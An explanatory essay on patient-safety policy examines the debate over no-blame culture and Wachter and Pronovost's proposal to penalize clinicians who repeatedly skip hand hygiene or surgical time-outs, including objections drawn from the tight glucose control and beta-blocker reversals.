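# Arguments for sanctioning clinicians who persistently violate safety rules

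## Errors, rule violations and no-blame culture

Patient safety is the field of medicine that deals with harm caused by care itself, such as a wrong dose, an infection caught on the ward, or an operation on the wrong knee. It took shape around 2000, when its leading figures urged hospitals to look for the causes of such harm in how they organized work, and to stop punishing whichever doctor or nurse had been closest to the patient. Within a decade, some of those figures had doubts about applying this approach to clinicians who knew a safety rule, could follow it, and kept breaking it. In 2009 the American physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost proposed that hospitals penalize such clinicians. The argument over their proposal relies on distinctions that safety researchers had drawn earlier, often with aircraft and power stations in mind.

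### Hand hygiene and the surgical time-out

Hand hygiene, one of two routine procedures that recur throughout the dispute, means cleaning the hands at set points in a patient's care. Everyone who touches patients has this duty. The World Health Organization teaches five such points: before touching a patient, before a clean procedure such as inserting a catheter, after contact with body fluids, after touching the patient, and after touching the bed or equipment nearby. Clinicians usually rub alcohol gel all over their hands until the skin is dry, which takes up to half a minute, but visibly dirty hands need soap and water. Cleaning stops microbes from travelling on a clinician's skin from one patient to the next, or from a patient's skin into a wound or a vein. A doctor who examines fifteen patients on a morning round has at least thirty occasions to clean their hands, although one cleaning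 can cover both leaving a patient and reaching the next. Compliance is the share of these occasions on which the cleaning happens.

The surgical time-out takes place just before the first incision. One member of the team, often a nurse, calls a halt. The surgeon, anesthetist and nurses stop and confirm aloud the patient's identity, the procedure and the site, checking against the consent form and the mark on the skin. If anyone disagrees, nobody cuts until the team has settled the matter. The time-out guards against operating on the wrong patient, doing the wrong procedure or opening the wrong side. These mistakes are rare, so a surgeon can skip the time-out for years without seeing one.

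### Errors and violations

A nurse may not clean her hands because an alarm distracted her as she reached for the dispenser, or because she decided she had no time. The British psychologist James Reason, who supplied much of the field's vocabulary, treated these as different kinds of act. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), sorts errors by what the person intended. If the plan was adequate but the action went wrong, the error is a slip or a lapse. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a physician adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys but uses the wrong formula.

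A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. David Marx, an American engineer and attorney who worked on aviation safety before he turned to hospitals, gives an example in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). A new phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood samples, is on an early morning shift. She knows she must label the tubes at the bedside. But she has already checked the patient's armband, and the patient is cross about the bright lights, so she turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse puts down an unlabelled tube of blood beside her, and the phlebotomist mistakes it for one of her own and writes her patient's name on it. The laboratory determines the patient's blood type from the wrong tube, and the patient has a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

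Leaving the bedside with blank tubes was a violation, and it made possible the slip of labelling the nurse's tube. Reason thought this pattern was general. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, he observes that breaking a rule need not hurt anyone, and that the danger lies in the errors people make while breaking it. Most violations therefore do no harm, and the person breaking the rule reliably saves time at once, with only a small chance of a later accident.

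### Why medicine adopted the systems approach

In the late 1990s Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor and one of the founders of the patient safety movement, told a congressional subcommittee that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors. By Marx's account of the testimony, Leape said staff often reported only what they could not conceal because "we punish people for making mistakes." The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) then brought medical error to wide attention by estimating that it caused between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year in the United States. The report explained that an error usually has several contributing causes, and that blaming one person leaves them all in place for the next person.

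The systems approach explains and tries to prevent harm through the design of work, equipment, staffing and incentives. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted it with a "person approach" that traces harm to carelessness or bad character and responds with posters, retraining and discipline. He compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Some holes come from what people do at the bedside, and others from decisions made elsewhere that leave staff short-handed or with alarms nobody trusts. Harm reaches a patient only when holes in many slices line up, so a hospital that disciplines the last person involved has dealt with only one hole. Similarly, when British researchers studied trains that had run past red signals, they found that a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases, which suggests that poor signal placement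 mattered more than bad driving.

A hospital can't find the flaws in its systems unless staff report their errors and near misses, and staff who expect punishment keep quiet. In a no-blame culture, management therefore promises not to punish individuals for errors. Analysts then use the reports to find the flaws that lead different people into the same errors, and redesign the work around them. *Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012) gives two reasons why the new field of patient safety adopted this approach. It was largely correct, since most errors come from good people trying their best. It also had a political purpose, because American doctors associated any talk of "medical errors" with malpractice suits, and Wachter thought a promise of no blame was the only hope of engaging them.

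No-blame culture in health care was modeled on aviation, where the protection was narrower than the name suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed not to act against the license of a pilot who reported breaking a regulation, but only if the breach was inadvertent rather than deliberate.

The figures usually offered in support of leniency also come from aviation. Reason cites aircraft maintenance, where some 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless, and his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) estimates that around 10% of actions contributing to bad events are culpable. Both figures cover conduct that came to light because something went wrong. A skipped time-out rarely leads to harm and so rarely prompts an inquiry, which means a hospital cannot use either figure to estimate how many of its skipped time-outs were honest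 errors.

### Reason's case against a blanket amnesty

Reason did not hold the no-blame view, although its advocates often cite him. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) called a blanket amnesty for unsafe acts "neither feasible nor desirable". He wrote that a small proportion of such acts deserve severe sanctions, naming reckless non-compliance and substance abuse in particular. By 2004 he credited no-blame culture with improving on the punitive cultures before it, but faulted it for failing to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly did dangerous things.

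Reason's argument concerned colleagues as much as the offender. In most organizations, he said, the people doing the hazardous work know who habitually bends the rules. Watching those people get away with it every day damages morale and teaches everyone else that management does not mean what it says. Wachter quotes a stronger version from Reason's 1997 book, in which Reason argues that seeing offenders punished is satisfying and shows where the boundaries lie, and that "severe sanctions for the few can protect the innocence of the many."

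Reason was writing about hazardous work in general, although Wachter introduces the passage as being about clinicians. In the 1998 paper, the people most at risk from a worker who bends the rules are those working alongside him. In a hospital the risk falls mainly on patients, who usually don't know which doctors skip the hand gel. That arguably strengthens the case for stepping in, but it weakens the comparison on morale, because colleagues who are in no danger themselves may resent the offender less. Reason offered no measurements either way, and he did not expect much from penalties as a general remedy for violations. His later chapter recommends increasing the benefits of following procedures, by making them quick and workable, ahead of increasing the penalties for breaking them.

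### Just culture and its tests

Reason's alternative was a just culture, a policy that protects honest error but allows discipline for some kinds of conduct, with the line stated in advance. Reason shows that this line can't simply separate errors from violations by extending an example of Marx's, in which aircraft technicians inspect a fuselage at night and miss a crack. One walks underneath with a flashlight to save himself the effort of fetching a work stand and bright lights, as he should have. Another does the same because the stand is broken, there are no lights and the plane is about to leave. Both broke the procedure on purpose, but Reason blames the first technician and holds the company responsible in the second case.

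Marx proposed judging people by the risk they knowingly took. His scheme had four labels in 2001 and five in 2019, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), but the widely cited version has three. Human error is inadvertent, and the manager consoles the person. At-risk behavior is a shortcut whose risk the person does not see or believes is justified, such as rolling through a stop sign at a quiet crossing, and the manager coaches the person. Reckless behavior is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, such as driving drunk, and the manager disciplines the person.

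The patient's outcome does not affect the sorting. Marx had seen the opposite policy at a Texas hospital that scored nurses' medication errors. A patient's death added 70 points, and a nurse who scored above 55 could be dismissed. He estimated that a well-meaning nurse whose patient died could score in the 80s or 90s, while an intoxicated nurse who was lucky would score between 10 and 20.

The American safety experts Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard devised another test. As Wachter reports it, a manager considering punishment works through four questions:

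- Was the person knowingly impaired?
- Did the person consciously decide to do something unsafe?
- Would others with similar training and experience probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances?
- Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

Impairment, conscious choice or a history of unsafe acts counts toward punishment, as does a judgement that others would not have done the same. Asking what others would have done is called the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston, a training captain at the airline Aer Lingus. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same.

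The phlebotomist's case is a fair test of Marx's three categories. Her supervisor has two acts to judge. Picking up the nurse's tube was human error, which calls for consolation. Labelling away from the bedside was a choice, but she had already identified the patient and saw no serious danger left, so it was at-risk behavior, which calls for coaching. Marx, using the older labels, also found a knowing violation but no recklessness.

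Frankel and Leonard's questions lead to much the same conclusion, but less easily. She was not impaired, and nothing in the story suggests a history of unsafe acts. Whether she consciously did something unsafe is harder to answer, because she chose to break the rule but did not think she was endangering anyone. The judgment then depends mostly on the substitution test. If her colleagues also label tubes at the station when a patient complains, punishing her would penalize one person for the ward's habit.

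Suppose her supervisor has coached her, explained how tubes get mixed up and warned her, and then catches her doing it for the sixth time. She is now a persistent violator, someone who keeps breaking a known, workable rule after education, feedback and warning. She can hardly claim not to know the risk, so under Marx's scheme her conduct moves toward recklessness, unless she sincerely believes that her own care makes the shortcut safe. Under Frankel and Leonard's scheme, her choice and her history both count against her. Yet if everyone on the shift does the same, the substitution test still supports leniency, and neither scheme includes a rule for weighing that result against the other factors.

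People who accept the same definitions can still disagree about a single event. Eng and Schweikart (2020), in *Why Accountability Sharing in Health Care Organizational Cultures Means Patients Are Probably Safer*, discuss a Tennessee nurse who dismissed five pop-up warnings while taking a paralyzing drug from a dispensing cabinet in place of a sedative. The patient died. On one reading, the nurse picked the wrong drug by accident, had drifted into a common habit of overriding the cabinet, and should receive support and education. On another, she was as reckless as a driver who texts. The readings differ over what she was aware of, which a flowchart cannot determine.

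Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, complain that schemes for sorting conduct into categories are mechanical and treat the individual as if she worked alone. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, interviewed in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), called drawing up the categories the easy part, since somebody still has to decide which one a colleague's conduct belongs in. He cited research in American hospitals in which doctors typically found the results just and nurses typically found them unjust.

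In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Wachter asked Marx about the doctor who keeps failing to wash his hands. Marx replied that everyone would call a surgeon reckless for refusing to scrub before an operation. The same surgeon might clean his hands only about half the time on ward rounds, and nobody would even coach him, because the hospital had come to accept it. Marx saw compliance with time-outs slipping in the same way. He said a hospital could declare that skipping one was reckless, but it would have to act on the declaration, because its employees would test whether it meant it.

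## The case Wachter and Pronovost made for penalties

Doubts about no-blame culture appeared in print several years before Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties. Leape had told Congress that hospitals heard about few errors because they punished people for making them. But he also told Wachter, for a book published in 2004, that hospitals must set standards and enforce them, and that when a doctor doesn't follow them, "something has to happen. Today, nothing does." Leape thought this left doctors with no real incentive to follow the rules.

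Leape's two complaints are compatible, because in Congress he was talking about people who had made mistakes, and in the book about doctors who disregarded a standard. He also called the tolerance of bad doctors and nurses "just another systems problem." On that view, incentives are part of a hospital's system, just as gel dispensers are, so a hospital that starts enforcing its rules is repairing its system.

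Goldmann, a physician, had already used hand hygiene as the test case in *System Failure versus Personal Accountability* (2006). Goldmann faulted hospitals as well as their staff. Many hospitals had no program to ensure that caregivers knew exactly how much alcohol to apply, how long to rub their hands and which areas of skin mattered most. A hospital can hardly accuse a doctor of defying a rule it never taught her to carry out, and Wachter and Pronovost later made education one of their conditions for penalties.

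In *Don't Just Blame the System* (2008), the Harvard physician and sociologist Nicholas Christakis made a moral objection to systems thinking. He credited it with gains, including thousands of lives saved by computerized drug ordering, but called it "conveniently self exculpatory" because it excused both individual doctors and the profession. He argued that doctors take the blame when treatment fails because they want the credit when it succeeds, and that most doctors he knew took the blame even when they had done nothing wrong. He also doubted that a bereaved family would find any comfort in hearing that better software might have prevented a fatal drug error.

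Christakis wanted doctors to recover a sense of personal responsibility, and he proposed no penalties. His examples included a medication error and an instrument left inside a patient, which are usually errors in Reason's sense rather than violations. Conscience is also a weak safeguard for hand hygiene. A surgeon who leaves a clamp in a patient will probably find out, but a doctor who doesn't clean his hands rarely learns which infection he caused, if any, so he has no particular patient to feel responsible for.

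### The argument in steps

On October 1, 2009, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published Wachter and Pronovost's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009). Wachter was a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Pronovost, an anesthesiologist at Johns Hopkins, was best known for developing checklists that prevent bloodstream infections and other harm. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

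1. The safety practice guards against a serious harm, and following it makes that harm less likely.
2. The hospital has removed the obstacles to following it.
3. Clinicians who still keep omitting the practice are choosing to omit it.
4. The hospital can find out fairly who they are.
5. Penalties would make them follow the practice more often.

Therefore, the hospital should penalize clinicians who repeatedly omit the practice.

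Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion because penalties do too much harm. When a hospital suspends a surgeon, her patients wait longer for their operations, and her colleagues may become less willing to report their own errors. Wachter and Pronovost therefore also had to assume that penalties prevent more harm than they cause.

They had large numbers to support the first premise. *Preventing Medical Errors*, an announcement of the paper in Infection Control Today, cites an estimated 100,000 deaths a year in the United States from infections that patients pick up during treatment, and about 4,000 operations a year at the wrong site. These figures measure the size of the problem, not how many deaths or wrong-site operations would be prevented if every clinician followed the rules.

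### Gel dispensers, unsigned paperwork and pilots

Most of the argument's remaining support came from hand hygiene. In *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009), a post on The Health Care Blog that summarized the paper, Wachter put compliance at 30 to 70% in most hospitals and called a rate above 80% a near-miracle. When he asked people what they were doing to improve their rates, they always said they were trying to fix the system. But walking around the hospital, he saw gel dispensers every two feet and glossy photographs of smiling clinical leaders cleaning their hands. He concluded that failure to clean hands was no longer mainly a systems problem but an accountability problem.

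The gel dispensers are good evidence that a doctor could have cleaned her hands, but they don't show why she didn't. Wachter attributed thousands of deaths a year to people who "choose not to (or forget to)" clean their hands or carry out other safety steps, but forgetting is a lapse, not a violation. He also welcomed further changes to the system, such as alarms that go off when someone approaches a patient without using the dispenser. Such an alarm would be most useful to people who forget.

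A hospital-wide rate also cannot identify persistent violators. Suppose ten doctors each have thirty occasions to clean their hands in a morning, and together they do so on 150 of the 300. Five of them might clean their hands every time and five never, which would leave the hospital with five people to deal with. Or all ten might do so about half the time, and the hospital would have to penalize everyone, or whoever an observer happened to see. Wachter and Pronovost's argument is much stronger in the first case, because five colleagues doing the same work have shown that the rule can be followed.

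Wachter drew his most effective comparison from his own hospital, which would suspend him if he failed to sign his discharge dictations, the summaries that doctors record when patients go home, but would do nothing if he chose not to clean his hands for the next five years. Landro (2009), in the *Wall Street Journal* blog item *Safety Gurus*, attributes the difference to money, since insurers require signed summaries before they pay the hospital's bill.

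The comparison with unsigned summaries shows that hospitals can discipline doctors when they want to, so it is hard for an administrator to claim that suspending one is impossible. It is less useful as a model for enforcing hand hygiene, because a clerk can find an unsigned summary in a file, but a missed cleaning is detected only if somebody is watching.

The pilot comparison came from Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who had landed a disabled jet on the Hudson River earlier in 2009. Wachter asked him what would happen if a pilot refused to complete a preflight checklist. Sullenberger said that the copilot would never agree to take off, and that the airline would then fire the pilot. Wachter wrote that following an accepted safety procedure is no longer a choice in aviation.

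Hospitals differ from airlines in ways that weaken the comparison. Neerukonda (2011) noted in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* that pilots work for the airline, whereas many American doctors do not work for the hospital. One reader of Wachter's post pointed out that pilots who skip procedures risk their own lives. Another thought hand washing was too mundane and repetitive to compare with preparing a plane to land.

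Sullenberger's answer also describes two safeguards, the copilot's refusal and then the firing. A surgical team could copy the refusal directly, because a nurse can decline to hand over the scalpel until the team has paused. Nobody stands beside a doctor at each of the thirty hand cleanings on a morning round, so hospitals would have to rely on penalties imposed afterwards. The comparison is therefore stronger support for enforcing the time-out than for enforcing hand hygiene.

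### No blame as a tool

Wachter and Pronovost regarded "no blame" as a tactic for making care safer, which was often extremely useful but wrong for some well-established safety practices. Many administrators and clinicians thought punishing anyone over patient safety was wrong in principle. Wachter and Pronovost replied that no blame is not a "moral imperative," and that patients certainly don't see it as one.

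Wachter and Pronovost treated no-blame culture and penalties as tools for making care safer, so their case for penalties depends on the results. If hospitals should set aside no-blame culture where it fails to make care safer, they should also set aside penalties that fail to raise compliance, or that frighten staff out of reporting and so reduce safety overall.

Wachter and Pronovost also warned that if doctors kept reflexively invoking the no-blame approach, regulators and state legislatures would probably see it as "guild behavior" and intrude further on medicine with blunter legal and financial penalties. They argued that the profession could best protect itself by enforcing its own rules. This gives doctors a reason to accept penalties, but it has no bearing on whether penalties protect patients. Wachter and Pronovost said their main reason for supporting penalties was to save lives.

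Wachter had reason to expect outsiders to be unimpressed by the profession's record of policing itself. In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Is Hospital Peer Review a Sham?*, he described committees that rubber-stamp a doctor's credentials unless the doctor is under felony indictment or too drunk to walk down a corridor. His 2012 paper cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of physicians accepted a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague. Of those who could name such a colleague, a third admitted they had not reported them. Wachter blamed a professional culture that trains doctors to be collegial, and specialties so narrow that a doctor's reviewers are likely to be either colleagues or competitors.

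### What must come before a penalty

Wachter and Pronovost did not want hospitals to begin with suspensions. Wachter's 2012 paper lists six conditions, all of which must hold before a hospital considers holding individuals to account for neglecting a practice:

- The safety problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that following the practice makes harm less likely.
- The hospital has taught clinicians the practice and the evidence for it.
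- The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and has dealt with any unanticipated consequences.
- Physicians understand which behaviors they will have to answer for.
- The hospital has developed a fair and transparent system of auditing, for which Wachter and Pronovost made separate proposals.

Infection Control Today counted eight principles in the 2009 paper. One, which the 2012 list omits, is that the hospital must already have tried retraining and counseling. The announcement stressed that penalties should apply only after warnings and counseling have failed to change a person's behavior. Wachter repeated this point in an interview for *Is it time to put no blame in the corner*, in Today's Hospitalist, distinguishing people who occasionally slip from repeat violators whom the hospital has already educated and warned.

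The first time a surgeon starts an operation without a time-out, someone reminds her of the rule and finds out what happened. If the consent form was missing and the team went ahead without it, the hospital has a paperwork problem to fix. If the form was there and she skips the time-out again, she gets counseling and an explicit warning that the next omission will have consequences. She becomes a persistent violator, and a candidate for suspension, only if she continues after that warning.

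The six conditions don't specify how many omissions count as persistent, and the same number can't suit every safety practice. A doctor with thirty occasions to clean his hands each morning will miss fifteen in a five-day week even if he complies 90% of the time, a rate that would make him one of the best in most hospitals. A surgeon who does five operations a week and complies with the time-out at the same rate will skip one about every two weeks. A hospital that counted omissions without counting occasions would suspend the first doctor long before the surgeon.

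Wachter and the board of the Lucian Leape Institute later restated the case with a looser requirement for evidence. They argued in *The 'Must Do' List* (2015) that some safety practices should no longer be optional for individual clinicians. According to Healthcare IT News' *Wachter on patient safety musts*, a practice could qualify if either research or expert consensus supported its effectiveness, and flu vaccination joined hand washing at the top of the list. Expert consensus is easier to obtain than strong evidence, so hospitals could enforce more rules on weaker grounds.

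### The suggested penalties

The penalties in the 2009 paper mostly consisted of suspending a clinician's privileges, the hospital's permission to treat patients there. Landro and Infection Control Today agree on the penalties for neglecting hand hygiene and the time-out, but they differ over which other practices carry retraining or suspension. Landro lists handoffs, in which one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another, and site marking, in which the surgeon marks the skin where they will operate. Infection Control Today also counts four practices, but it names the checklist for inserting catheters as the third.

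| Practice repeatedly neglected | Suggested penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand hygiene | Loss of patient care privileges for one week | Landro; Infection Control Today |
| Patient handoffs | Loss of privileges for one week | Landro |
| Surgical time-out | Loss of access to the operating room for two weeks | Landro; Infection Control Today |
| Marking the surgical site | Loss of privileges for two weeks | Landro |
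| Catheter checklist | Similar to the penalty for the time-out | Infection Control Today |

According to Infection Control Today, the penalties for hand hygiene and time-out violations would also include retraining and loss of pay during the suspension. The proposal follows Marx's scheme in that the penalty doesn't depend on whether a patient was harmed. A surgeon who repeatedly skipped the time-out would lose two weeks in the operating room even if every operation had been on the correct side.

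Pronovost described the penalties as a practical attempt to hold people accountable, and he expected each hospital to adapt them to its own circumstances. He also expected resistance. He told Landro that many doctors still rejected checklists and didn't feel bound by hand-washing rules, and that some came to his talks "to throw spears at me."

By 2012 Wachter was describing a wider range of discipline, from stern rebukes to fines and suspensions, but he did not extend this to criminal punishment. In *Should health care workers go to jail for medical errors?* (2009), published two months after his paper with Pronovost, he discussed Julie Thao, a Wisconsin nurse prosecuted over a medication error. He wrote that she had bypassed some safety rules but "most certainly did not deserve jail time."

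### Nurses, doctors and hospitals

Wachter's 2012 paper added an explanation of why hospitals had been so reluctant to discipline doctors. Some hospitals had disciplined nurses for reckless behavior but not doctors, which Wachter called clear evidence of a double standard. He traced it to the fact that nurses were hospital employees, while most American doctors were self-employed and brought hospitals patients and revenue. A hospital that annoyed a busy surgeon might lose her to a competitor, so hospital leaders concentrated on attracting doctors and had little enthusiasm for setting and enforcing rules.

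Wachter and Pronovost wanted the same standards for everyone. Wachter told Today's Hospitalist that the rules must apply to the chief of neurosurgery as they do to a nurse. The double standard is a strong objection to penalizing nurses alone, but a weaker argument for penalizing doctors, because a hospital could also end it by no longer disciplining nurses.

If Wachter's explanation is right, the hospitals that most need to discipline a doctor may be the ones that would be hurt most by losing her. Wachter noted that more American doctors were becoming employees, which would reduce their leverage. He expected Britain, with its different health care system, to reach different answers.

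He also asked whether hospitals or individual clinicians should be accountable. By 2012 the outside intervention that Wachter and Pronovost had warned of in 2009 was arriving in the United States, but most of the pressure fell on hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people, was about to start penalizing hospitals, but not individual clinicians, for poor results on safety and quality. Hospitals were beginning to pass this pressure down to their departments and staff.

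Passing the pressure down can go too far. Wachter illustrated this with Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader at an American teaching hospital. After a serious error, she would call the nurse into her office and ask, "Did you do this on purpose?" If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson took the blame herself, saying she was responsible for creating safe systems.

Ives-Erickson's question works well for errors but is harder to answer after a violation. The phlebotomist who labelled her tubes at the nurses' station left the bedside on purpose but mixed up the tubes by accident, so she could truthfully answer yes or no. If she kept leaving the bedside after several warnings, Ives-Erickson would still have to decide whether the cause was the phlebotomist's choices or the way the hospital had arranged her work.

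Wachter's main example of individual failure supports accountability in general more than it supports the penalties he and Pronovost designed for simple, repeated tasks. A 36-year-old man hit his head playing basketball and went to a rural hospital that had no scanner. A neurologist at the regional hospital twice refused by telephone to accept him. Another doctor arranged the transfer, and the man deteriorated overnight. The neurologist said he would see him in the morning, but by then the man had died of a stroke caused by the injury. Wachter regarded the refusal to come in as a personal failing, and many readers will agree. But the neurologist had made a series of bad judgments about a difficult diagnosis, and Wachter does not mention any clear, audited rule that the neurologist broke.

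Wachter thought the patient safety movement had at first focused too much on systems. According to The Hospitalist, he guessed at a 2009 conference that the shift toward accountability would also go too far. His 2012 paper proposed judging the balance between the two by whether patients felt the profession took errors seriously, whether clinicians felt fairly treated and, most importantly, whether care had become safer.

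### Choice and deterrence

A hospital can act to make several of the argument's premises true. It can limit penalties to practices with good evidence behind them, train its staff, move its dispensers and pay for auditors, and it can hold off on penalties until it has finished. The argument depends most on the claims that the remaining noncompliance is a choice and that penalties would reduce it, because a hospital could meet all six of Wachter's conditions and still find that either claim was false.

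Repeated violations are some evidence of choice, because a doctor whom the hospital has taught, reminded and warned is less likely to have simply forgotten the rule. But a clinician whose job makes the rule hard to follow would also build up a long record of omissions. The doctor who covers the busiest ward may look like the worst offender in the hospital. Before treating her record as defiance, the hospital would need to compare her with colleagues who do the same work under the same pressure, as the substitution test requires.

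The claim about deterrence was a prediction, with no hospital's results to support it. Wachter wrote that neither he nor Pronovost had come across a single hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitual failure to follow reasonable safety rules. Bessler, a physician who headed one of the largest American companies supplying hospital doctors, agreed with the paper's premise in *The Hospitalist* (2009) but expected hospital-wide discipline to be difficult to introduce. He thought the best "stick" was to show doctors their own performance data, because doctors are competitive. The dispute continued in letters to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Peled wrote about the soundness of the rules, and *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*, by Dekker and Hugh (2010), discussed the use of penalties.

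Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties mainly to save lives, so their main argument would fail if penalties did not raise compliance. Reason's argument about morale would still hold, but a hospital that relied on it alone would be suspending doctors for the sake of their colleagues, with no evidence that its patients were safer.

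## Which safety rules are sound enough to enforce

A penalty that makes clinicians follow a rule more often protects patients only if the rule is a good one. In a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2010, Harry Peled, a physician in Fullerton, California, asked Wachter and Pronovost who gets to decide what counts as a critical safety practice. He was thinking of a practice that safety organizations had spent years urging intensive care doctors to adopt, and that a large trial had just found increased deaths.

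### Tight glucose control

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even if they are not diabetic, and those with very high levels are more likely to die. In tight glucose control, nurses infuse insulin to bring a patient's blood sugar down to a normal level, roughly 80 to 110 milligrams per deciliter. Conventional treatment allows levels up to about 180 or 200. The main danger of tight control is severe hypoglycemia, blood sugar low enough to threaten the patient's life.

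The case for tight control came mostly from a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in a single surgical unit in Leuven, Belgium, where it cut deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%. Robbins and Singarajah (2011), in *Critical Care Review*, report that by 2005 two influential American bodies were recommending it as a core quality measure for every hospital in the country: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which campaigns for safer care.

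Some doctors had reasons for holding out. Nearly two-thirds of the Leuven patients were recovering from heart surgery, and most received unusually large amounts of glucose by drip. Two editorials in late 2005 urged hospitals to wait for bigger trials. Wiener, Wiener and Larson (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* and noted that the official recommendations still relied largely on one trial. Peled recalled that many clinicians who opposed the target were told they were simply behind on evidence-based medicine.

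The biggest of the awaited trials was NICE-SUGAR. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a target of 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients in the tight-control group had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 in the conventional group (24.9%). Tight control was associated with about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycemia occurred in 206 patients under tight control and 15 under conventional control.

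Suppose a hospital had adopted Wachter and Pronovost's penalties in 2006 and applied them to its glucose target. An intensive care doctor keeps her patients at about 150, even after the hospital has taught her the target, counseled her and warned her. The hospital sees a persistent violator and suspends her for two weeks, and she gives in. Her patients now get, in effect, the treatment given to the trial's tight-control group instead of its conventional group. At the trial's rates, about five more of her next 200 patients would die than if she had not changed.

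There were many such doctors. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 176,505 patients in 49 intensive care units and found that none of the units had practiced tight glucose control in the two years before the trial's results came out. Their patients' glucose levels matched those of the trial's conventional group.

Penalties would also have made the mistake harder to discover. Finfer and colleagues took their conventional target from surveys of what doctors in Australia, New Zealand and Canada were already doing. If hospitals had been suspending doctors for looser control, the investigators would have struggled to recruit a comparison group. Rinaldo Bellomo, who had co-written one of the editorials urging hospitals to wait, helped run the trial.

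Peled thought NICE-SUGAR had proved "quite definitively" that tight control caused excess deaths. Later evidence is less damning. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled the records of about 14,000 patients from 20 trials. In-hospital death rates were 27.3% under tight control and 26.8% under conventional control, a difference that could easily be chance. But tight control more than tripled the risk of severe hypoglycemia, and no subgroup of patients benefited. So tight control might not have killed more of the suspended doctor's patients, but the hospital would have punished her for refusing to expose them to a known danger with no benefit.

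It is less clear how far anyone had made tight control compulsory. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) lists it among the measures of the Surgical Care Improvement Project, a national program. Bratzler, whom Wachter called one of the country's leaders in developing quality measures, disputed this in a comment on Wachter's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009). He said the project's measure covered only heart surgery patients and set a blood glucose target of 200 or less, looser than the conventional target in NICE-SUGAR. He accepted that some hospitals had probably gone further on their own. This matters for Peled's objection because, under Wachter and Pronovost's proposal, each hospital decides which rules to enforce and whom to suspend.

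### What Wachter and Pronovost replied

Wachter himself had already argued much of Peled's case. In *ICU Glycemic Control*, posted six months before the paper on penalties, he complained that tight control had become standard practice based almost entirely on one result, and warned that a wrong quality measure can do "an awful lot of harm." He also saw one virtue in doctors' notorious slowness to change, which was that later studies had sometimes debunked a new practice by the time the laggards were ready to adopt it. Penalties are designed to end such delays, so they would also remove this protection.

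In their reply to Peled, Wachter and Pronovost agreed that hospitals should be sparing about which rules they enforce. A suitable practice should be relatively easy to follow and supported by strong, enduring evidence, and hospitals should already have tried and failed to improve compliance in other ways. They thought hand hygiene easily qualified. For tight glucose control and the timing of certain drugs, they preferred education, feedback and computerized prompts.

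By then everyone knew how NICE-SUGAR had turned out, so it was easy to leave glucose off the list. The reply is more convincing if its criteria would have excluded tight glucose control in 2005. The requirement that a practice be easy to follow would have excluded it. Wachter quoted the director of his hospital's intensive care units, who calculated that each glucose check took a nurse seven minutes, and that a nurse with two patients on the protocol spent about two hours of a 12-hour shift on it. Kaukonen and colleagues cite a German study in which 65% of units believed they were practicing tight control in patients with sepsis, but only 6% of patients were in the target range.

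Enforcing only rules that are easy to follow would not have excluded a rule to give beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Peled mentioned an official reversal over giving them immediately after a heart attack, but their use around surgery is a clearer example because giving a patient a pill is about as easy as cleaning one's hands. Esposito and colleagues describe how a Dutch trial in 1999 reported such a large survival benefit that the investigators stopped it early. The National Quality Forum, an American standards body, then put the drugs on its list of 30 safe practices. In 2008 a trial of more than 8,000 patients found that they increased deaths, and in 2012 the Dutch lead researcher's medical center reported scientific misconduct in his trials.

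Only the requirement for enduring evidence could have kept beta-blockers off a list of enforceable rules, and only if a hospital had interpreted it strictly and waited for other researchers to repeat the result. Wachter later endorsed a looser standard in *The 'Must Do' List*, under which expert consensus could be enough. That standard would have allowed both beta-blockers and tight glucose control onto the list. Two American specialist societies recommended tight glucose control in 2007 and 2008 and cited top-grade evidence for it.

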